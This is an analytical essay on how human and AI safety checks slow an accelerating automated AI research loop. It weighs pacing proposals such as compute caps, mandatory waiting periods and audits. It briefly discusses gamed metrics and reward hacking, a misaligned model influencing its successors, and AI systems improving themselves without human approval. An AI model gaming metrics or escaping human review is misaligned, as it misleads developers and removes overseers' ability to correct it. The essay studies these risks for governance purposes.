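Compute is easier to keep in proportion. If an AI checker reads everything the research agents write and uses the same amount of compute per page, its compute use grows exactly as fast as their output. Tests for rare misbehavior can also scale this way. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that its agents will take fewer than 30 bad actions during a generation. It needs to test about a tenth as many actions as the agents will take in that generation and find no bad ones. For fewer than three bad actions, it needs to test as many actions as the agents will take. The amount of testing is proportional to the work in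 both cases, but in the second the developer has to run twice as many actions in total.

Compute spent on checks is not available for research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labor⁰·⁵⁵ × compute⁰·⁴⁵. If checks take a share *c* of research compute and labor stays the same, the pace falls to (1 − *c*)⁰·⁴⁵ of what it was. A 10% share slows progress by about 5%, and a 50% share by about 27%. The loss is larger when AI agents do the research, because they run on compute too. Taking 10% from both the agents and their experiments slows progress by 10%. In both cases, checks that take a constant share of compute slow progress by a constant percentage, whereas a ten-day human check slows it by a larger percentage as research speeds up.

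Reviewers can work in parallel, so the labor a review takes differs from its calendar time. Suppose 20 reviewers spend ten days on each new model, and each generation contains the same amount of research. The labor is 200 person-days per generation whether the research took 90 days or three, so it stays proportional to the amount of research. But the developer needs more reviewers as generations get shorter. If the checks run alongside the research without delaying it, the developer needs about two full-time reviewers when a generation takes 90 days, 71 when it takes 2.8 days and nearly 2,300 when it takes about two hours.

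According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year. If developers used all of that growth for research, reviewers' hours would have to grow 4.6 times a year to keep checking the same fraction of the work. A developer that couldn't hire reviewers that fast would have to let people check a smaller fraction.

### A careful lineage and a rival without checks

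In the example with 90 days of machine work and ten days of checks, the time spent on machine work halves each generation. Suppose a rival does the same research at the same speed but skips every check. Assume also that any checks the careful lineage hands over to AI take as long as before in generation 0, then speed up with the rest of the loop. The table gives the length of the careful lineage's cycle as a multiple of the rival's.

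| Who does the ten days of checks | Generation 0 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do all of them | 1.1 | 4.6 | 115 |
| AI does nine days' worth, people do one | 1.1 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| AI does all of them | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In generation 5, the lineage that keeps one day of human checks takes 4.1 days per cycle, compared with the rival's 2.8. By generation 10, the rival takes about two hours and the careful lineage just over a day, nearly all of it spent waiting for people. A real training run is unlikely to take only two hours, but the table shows how even a small amount of remaining human time eventually takes up most of the cycle if the machine work keeps getting faster.

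Delegating 90% of the checks, like any single cut in checking time, only postpones the point at which human time reaches half of the cycle, here from generation 3.2 to 6.6. Delegating 99% postpones it to about generation 10. Each further halving of the remaining human time adds roughly one more generation. To hold human time at a tenth of the cycle, the developer would have to cut it from ten days to 7.5 hours in generation 5 and to 14 minutes in generation 10. As long as the machine work keeps accelerating, only full delegation would make checking time proportional to the rest of the cycle.

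A developer would presumably delegate routine code review and automated tests first and have humans keep deciding whether a new model is safe to use. The last day of human checking is therefore probably the hardest to give up, and the pressure to save time then falls on the check for which trusting an AI checker is hardest to justify.

A developer needs to delegate much less checking if the machine work can't shrink indefinitely. If a training run always takes 60 days, ten days of human checks make the careful cycle at most 1.17 times as long as the rival's, and one day makes it at most 1.02 times as long. If each generation instead needs only 15 days of reinforcement learning, the figures are 1.67 and 1.07. In a two-hour cycle, one day of human checks would make the careful cycle up to 13 times as long. A developer therefore has to compare the human time that remains after delegation with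 the shortest cycle its machines can achieve.

Even a proportional delay can leave a careful developer many generations behind. In the example without a minimum training time, the rival completes generation 10 on about day 180. On that day, the lineage with fully delegated checks is working on generation 3, and the one with human checks is on generation 2. The fully delegated lineage never falls more than 20 days behind, but near the end the rival completes many generations in that time. If training always took 60 days, the same delay would amount to a third of a generation. How much a constant 11% delay matters depends on how sharply the loop accelerates, and a developer that expects very fast acceleration has a motive to cut even automated checks that add little time.

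### Human checks at longer intervals

A developer could have people examine the lineage from time to time instead of delegating every check permanently. Suppose they spend ten days on a review after every 90 days of machine work, and the machine work needed for each generation is half that of the previous one until it reaches a minimum of one day. Human review then takes a constant 10% of the total time. The first review covers one generation, the second covers seven, and each later review covers about 90.

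Between human reviews, the lineage depends on AI checkers alone. If each handover to a new checker has a 99% chance of going well, the chance that all of them go well is 93% for seven handovers and 40% for 90. A fault that people find at the third review may have entered the lineage dozens of models earlier, and every model since then may have helped spread it.

The reviews may also get longer, because there is more to examine. If people need one day to catch up on each generation they missed, the review after 90 generations takes 90 days, and human time makes up half of the total again. They could look only at the latest model and ignore how it was made, but then they would be unlikely to notice a change in the training code that caused harm 50 generations earlier.

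Reviewing every fifth generation keeps the risk between reviews constant, at about 5% in this example. But once a generation takes one day, the lineage does five days of research and then waits ten days for human review, so review takes up two-thirds of the time. Fixing the interval in days instead would limit the delay, but the risk between reviews would grow as generations get shorter.

A third way is to schedule reviews by how much the models have improved. Under Pachocki's proposed limits, each review would cover a similar gain in ability, however many generations that gain took. Kaplan notes that researchers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so reviewers could start preparing before the model that crosses a limit is ready. But models would reach the limits in quicker succession as research sped up, so if each review took the same number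 of days, reviews would take up a growing share of the time.

Spacing therefore works best as a supplement to delegation, and the less a developer trusts its AI checkers, the shorter the intervals have to be.

### What the rival loses by skipping checks

Skipping checks can harm the rival's own research, which the comparison has so far left out. An undetected bug can ruin a training run, a false result can send researchers in the wrong direction, and a gamed metric can make a model look better than it is.

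In generation 0, a fault that forces the rival to repeat the whole generation adds 90 days, so a ten-day check that reliably prevents it saves time if more than one generation in nine would otherwise fail. By generation 4 the machine work takes only 5.6 days. The rival could then run every generation twice, in about 11 days, and still finish before a lineage that needs 15.6 days because of its human checks. A ten-day human check becomes less worthwhile as the loop speeds up, because repeating a failed generation takes less time. A fully delegated check keeps its value because it speeds up along with the repeated work. It saves time whenever more than one generation in nine would otherwise fail, however short the generations are.

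This changes if people have to repair the damage. When Anthropic froze its training environments in April, the repairs took about a month, and a faster model would not necessarily have shortened them much. If a fault stops the research for 30 days while people repair it, a ten-day human check makes up for the time it takes if it prevents such a fault in at least one generation in three. For a one-day check, one generation in 30 is enough. The rival keeps its advantage only if it can automate the repairs as well as the research.

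Gamed metrics may do more harm than failed runs, because work continues and nobody knows there is anything to repair. Suppose some of the rival's apparent improvements are false, so each of its models speeds up the machine work by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2. The loss compounds over generations. The rival finishes generation 5 on day 196.5, hours before a lineage with fully delegated checks, but it finishes generation 6 almost a day after that lineage and stays behind from then on. A lineage that spends ten days on human checks in every generation never catches up with the rival, since it completes generation 5 only on day 237.

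The size of these losses in practice is uncertain. In November, Epoch AI found that none of six models met the standard it expects of its employees on real tasks, but that doesn't show how much time poor work wastes later.

Some evidence suggests that fixing mistakes takes up less of people's work than it used to. Anthropic's *Economic Research* reports that the share of Claude Code sessions spent debugging fell by nearly half over seven months. That could mean the code has fewer bugs. But people also shifted toward giving Claude whole tasks, and in such sessions Claude may fix its own bugs without the session counting as debugging. The figures also cover Claude Code's users in general, whose work has little in common with training a frontier model.

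Most evidence on failed training runs comes from individual cases, such as the three days of reinforcement learning that Anthropic discarded in February. Nobody outside the companies can say how often runs fail, or whether developers with fewer checks have to repeat more of them.

AI can do some of the checking for false results with little extra compute or human time. Anthropic describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test 15 months later. A developer could have AI repeat a random tenth of its experiments for roughly a tenth more experimental compute, and people would only need to look at the discrepancies. Repetition exposes lucky results and some kinds of carelessness, but it wouldn't expose a gamed metric, because the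 second run would use the same faulty scoring.

A competitor that wants to move fast therefore still has good reason to review its training code, repeat surprising results and look for reward hacking that inflates its scores. It has much less reason to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, since most of that harm would fall on other people. A realistic rival keeps the checks that speed up its own research and drops the rest. That narrows the gap in the table, but the remaining gap comes from checks that protect everyone else, and better engineering alone gives a developer no reason to run them.

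### What developers spend on safety

In September 2026, Anthropic published one of the few figures on actual compute use. Safety research took about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute in the week of July 13–20. For the part of that work led by AI, the share was about 12%. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic calls these conservative estimates. They leave out work that improves both safety and capabilities, and compute for safety classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous use. Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share doesn't represent the company's total effort.

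In Tadepalli's model, moving that 6% to other research would speed up progress by a little under 3%, if labor stayed the same. This suggests that safety research, at its current size, slows progress only slightly. The figure doesn't measure how much checks slow progress, because safety research and checking only partly overlap. Basic research on how models represent concepts counts as safety research but doesn't check any particular model. A review of training code is a check, but it also helps to produce a better model, so Anthropic's definition of safety research would probably exclude it.

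A small change in what counts as safety research can greatly change its measured share. Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal for audited disclosures with an imaginary company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research and 4% for classifiers that look for misuse. The safety share of research is about 6% if only the other research counts, and 11% if the classifiers do too. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, so that companies can't exploit the definition to disguise such work as safety research. That makes sense for limiting capabilities research, but it would understate the resources a developer devotes to care.

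Tracking the safety share over time would reveal more than one week's figure. A single week can't show whether the share is rising or falling, and an unusually large training run that week could have distorted it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, so its spending on safety compute would have to grow just as fast to stay at 6%. Outsiders could plausibly verify the share over time. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

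### What they don't publish about time

Figures on human labor are rarer, but Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents gives an idea of how little of their work people now see. In August the agents made more than a billion decisions, and a system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews actions afterward and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Roughly the 50 most serious go to people.

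So people read about one flagged transcript in 2,000. At an hour each, this takes 50 hours a week, little more than one full-time job. If the agents' work doubled and people still read 50 transcripts a week, the labor would stay the same but the fraction they read would halve.

Elsewhere in the company, people still cause much of the delay. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarizes the company's October study of its workforce as finding that interactive Claude sessions spent about 80% of their time idle, waiting for someone to respond. If so, making Claude's work instantaneous would shorten a session by only about a fifth. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the same figure as 80% of session *delays*, which could be far less time. Fortin writes for a company that sells software for managing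 agents, so he has an interest in the more dramatic reading.

On either reading, the figure doesn't measure how much time checks take. An agent may be waiting for its next instruction rather than for approval, and the person it is waiting for may be busy with another agent. One engineer compared the work to babysitting, where a child who wants a juice box opened sounds as upset as one with a cut finger. People spend part of their time finding out which requests matter, and an AI system that sorted them well could save that time without taking over any decisions.

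The same study found that even nontechnical employees would need more than half of their working week to read everything their agents wrote. If output doubled once more, they would need more than a full week. Complete human review is already close to impossible for these employees, whatever the company is willing to pay.

No frontier developer has published how many days human checks add to each generation, how many hours people spend on them, or how either number has changed from one model to the next. Anthropic tracks how quickly its monitors review agents' actions, according to 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, but this doesn't measure how long a finished model waits for approval. Epoch AI divides the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs,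 but it has no category for checks and can't separate Anthropic's staff costs from the rest.

Chan and colleagues explain that companies would need tracking software and a way to protect employees' privacy to record how researchers divide their time, and a system for classifying each compute job to measure how compute is distributed. Calendar time should be easier to measure, because a developer presumably knows when training ended, when each evaluation finished and when its researchers got access to the model. Those dates for two or three consecutive generations would show whether the time spent waiting for people is shrinking as fast as the rest of the cycle.

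## Slowing the loop to the pace of human review

Human review slows a developer down, but it also gives people a chance to stop. If a person must approve each new model before it can start research, people can hold back a model that worries them. Without that check, the loop may produce several more models before anyone notices a problem. This is the argument for keeping the bottleneck and making every developer accept the delay.

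AI scientists from several countries endorsed the principle in 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In a consensus statement that Bodkin and colleagues quote, they opposed letting AI systems copy or improve themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". A developer could still automate most of its research under this principle, as long as people approved and took part in each improvement.

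The principle also suggests that a law could address the loss of human control directly by banning developers from fully closing the loop. A limit on training compute would cover a large run even if people check every step, but it would not cover a smaller developer whose AI systems improve their successors unsupervised.

Such a ban is hard to define. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing a range that runs from using AI to write code that filters data, as companies have done for years, to having AI build its successors without any human intervention or understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but respondents doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it. Requiring a person's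 approval is simple, but people can approve work they don't understand, so Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits.

### Why a shared delay changes the race

Suppose two developers would both rather wait than race. Each gains a lead if it continues while the other waits, and falls behind if it waits while the other continues. Each then has a reason to continue whatever the other does, so they race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leading companies as being in this position, since they increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary but each would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

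If a rule binds both developers, neither falls behind the other by waiting. Suppose neither may use a new model for research until 60 days after training. A developer that spends ten of those days on human review then loses no time to one that skips the review, though it still has to pay its reviewers.

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was in front. A credible agreement would also have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

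Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that in February Anthropic dropped its promise not to train any model without first guaranteeing that its safeguards were good enough. Kaplan said that stopping unilaterally "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors pressed ahead. Häggström (2026) rejects this reasoning in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, because he thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

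### From a statement to concrete rules

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the request was to prepare for a possible slowdown, not to begin one. OpenAI agreed that pacing might be needed, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2.

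In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to immediately establish a mutually agreed pacing framework. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work. Several groups have proposed specific mechanisms, but he considers many of them flawed.

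Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with other governments. The plan also includes capability checkpoints. As his November essay describes them, companies can't train or use a model that reaches a set capability level unless safety and security have improved to match. The length of the delay therefore depends on safety work, as it would under Pachocki's proposed limits on pretraining loss.

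The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, by Lifland and co-authors, describes four options:

- **A temporary pause.** The government could require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, which would leave none for training.
- **Compute requirements.** A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. It would have to publish the safety work, so it would gain little by disguising capabilities research as safety research, because competitors could use the results too.
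- **A mandatory lag.** Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research.
- **A risk limit.** Independent assessors with deep access would estimate the danger from each company's operations. The example is a limit of about 1% existential risk per month, which the proposal acknowledges is enormously high by the standards of aviation.

The project considers the risk limit the best option if assessors apply it well, because it rewards companies for using safer methods as well as for going slower. But it is also the easiest for companies to influence and for a hostile government to abuse, because it depends on the assessors' judgment.

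### How caps and lags differ

Larsen and Dean later proposed limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute. The company in their imaginary example currently uses 64%. In the model Tadepalli uses, that cut would roughly halve the pace of research if the amount of labor stayed the same. If AI agents did all the labor, the pace would fall to less than a quarter of what it was, because the agents would lose compute too.

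Halving the pace sets an accelerating loop back by about one generation. If the machine work takes 90 days in generation 0 and half as long in each later generation, halving the pace adds about 90 days to generation 0 but fewer than three to generation 5. Human checks still take a growing share of each cycle, but the growth is delayed by one generation. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that most of the extra time comes while models are relatively weak, although it would be more valuable later.

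Unlike a cap, a lag slows progress less at first and more as models become stronger. It also delays when a misaligned model can influence its successor. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as similar to lags or slightly better. Ideally, they would use both, because the cap would slow progress immediately and the lag's benefits would last longer.

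### A fixed wait in a loop that keeps getting faster

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that safety and security teams can use the model during the wait, and that Amodei calls the policy an experiment. Amodei proposes that a law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it.

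The effect depends on whether research continues during the wait. The table uses the same accelerating loop with no other checks and shows the day each generation's model is finished. In the columns where research continues, researchers use the newest model that has completed its wait.

| Generation | No wait | 14 days, research continues | 60 days, research continues | 270 days, research continues | 60 days, research stops |
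|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 135 | 142 | 165 | 180 | 195 |
| 2 | 158 | 172 | 210 | 270 | 278 |
| 3 | 169 | 190 | 240 | 360 | 349 |
| 4 | 174 | 201 | 263 | 405 | 414 |
| 5 | 177 | 208 | 278 | 450 | 477 |

A 60-day wait delays generation 5 by 100 days if research continues during the wait and by 300 days if it stops. A 14-day wait with continued research delays it by 31 days. If only one company adopted the 14-day wait, it would be about a month behind an otherwise identical rival by generation 5. Parekh reports that, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

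If research stops during the wait, the loop settles at about one generation every 60 days. If research continues, the loop keeps accelerating, and six more generations finish in the 45 days after generation 5. On day 300, four finished models are waiting at once. Reviewers have 60 days for each model but must check more and more models at the same time. To keep the workload steady, the agency would have to lengthen the wait as research sped up, or limit how many models a company may train.

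More detailed forecasts also find modest delays. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, as did Lifland:

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
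| 60-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

The pretraining delay has little effect because other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect. These figures are highly uncertain, and the two analyses share a model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% compute cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, his proposed waiting period alone would not provide that much time.

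### Could anyone verify it?

Anthropic describes a pause as harder to verify than limits on most weapons, because training runs use general-purpose equipment and are easier to hide than missile silos. A company or country that secretly continued training during a pause could take the lead. Earlier arms control agreements relied on inspection systems and trust that took decades to build.

Verification is easier within one country, where evaluators can work inside the companies. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash of each model, a short fingerprint of its exact weights. For a set number of days after that, the developer could use the model only for safety testing. The hash would show which version had been through the waiting period.

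A hash can't show what a company does on computers that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a simple waiting period therefore requires a reliable account of how companies use their compute. In Larsen and Dean's plan, companies log every computing job and auditors check the records. Larsen and Dean consider the basic version too weak to withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Auditors would still have to decide which work counts as capabilities research.

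### Countries that keep going

The US Treasury objects that America can't pause because China won't, as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress, for example by training on the outputs of American models. It puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The US could speed up again if China came close. Improving security during the pause could even extend the lead, since anyone who steals a model immediately gains its capabilities.

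Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, emphasizes a different advantage, which is that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI does more of the research, extra compute becomes equivalent to extra researchers, so a country with more compute could recover lost time. Parrack also notes that this could fail, for instance if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls on chips broke down.

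These replies support a short delay better than a long one. A lead of several months allows a few delays of several weeks each, but not years of safety research. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

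### What happens during the wait

A waiting period gives reviewers time but doesn't require a company to use it for review. Anthropic's policy restricts what researchers may do with a new model for 14 days, separate from any requirement to complete a particular test. annawang would tie the wait to safety testing, with a minimum of ten days at first that could later rise to 90. Amodei's legislative proposals would also require independent testing, and a risk assessment whenever a company starts using a new frontier model internally.

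Anthropic's recent pretraining delay gives some evidence that a company can use such a pause well. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the company postponed the run by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that this helped it move people to security and monitoring. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Parekh adds that Anthropic's own models found many of them, and that more than 100 staff are moving to safety and security work. Better security makes an unsafe model less dangerous, but it doesn't show whether people understand the next one. Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of the pacing proposals they examined makes further development depend on that understanding.

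### The costs of delay

Delay also postpones AI's benefits. Amodei supports slowing down even though his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a way to avoid some of this loss by taking compute for safety research from customers instead of from capabilities research. If full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving customers' compute to safety research early reduces that to 51% in the model's main scenario. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

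If that is right, slowing research adds little to a large investment in safety. But the result depends on how readily compute produces safety knowledge. More compute does little to speed up human review or laboratory trials, and a delay is most useful for those checks.

A pause can also make later progress more abrupt. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave large amounts of compute unused for capabilities research, which would allow very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. annawang would let companies keep training during the wait because better algorithms could otherwise accumulate and produce a sudden jump.

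Another objection concerns who sets the rules. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was ahead of its rivals when he called for a slowdown. Nolan reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused Anthropic of using regulation to slow its competitors, which the company denies. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. A public authority could address both problems, though it would need enough expertise to judge the companies' claims.

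### What the developers plan to do

Developers are meanwhile planning to automate more of the work. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that their plans necessarily reduce human oversight, because there aren't enough people to monitor all the AI researchers the companies want to run. She describes a future research leader who receives AI-written reports that arrive faster than anyone can read them and cover work that even experts can't follow.

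Piper quotes OpenAI as reporting strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company says automated research will produce models that directly improve human welfare. Pachocki strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, but warns that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable.

Anthropic's position is more openly divided. Amodei says it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI build its successors without human intervention and understanding. But Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying that Anthropic is pushing toward having Claude start most agents while people monitor "by exception". Cherny is describing how the company develops software, not saying that Claude would approve its own successor. Still, people would have less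 direct knowledge of the work when they had to decide whether to approve one.

Piper wrote a few days before Amodei's first essay on pacing. Since then, Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company, adopted the 14-day wait and delayed the full internal use of one frontier model. These steps slow the loop or let more people observe it, but they don't reverse the plan to automate the research. The 14-day wait ends on schedule even if no one has finished studying the model, though another of Anthropic's checks could still hold the model back.
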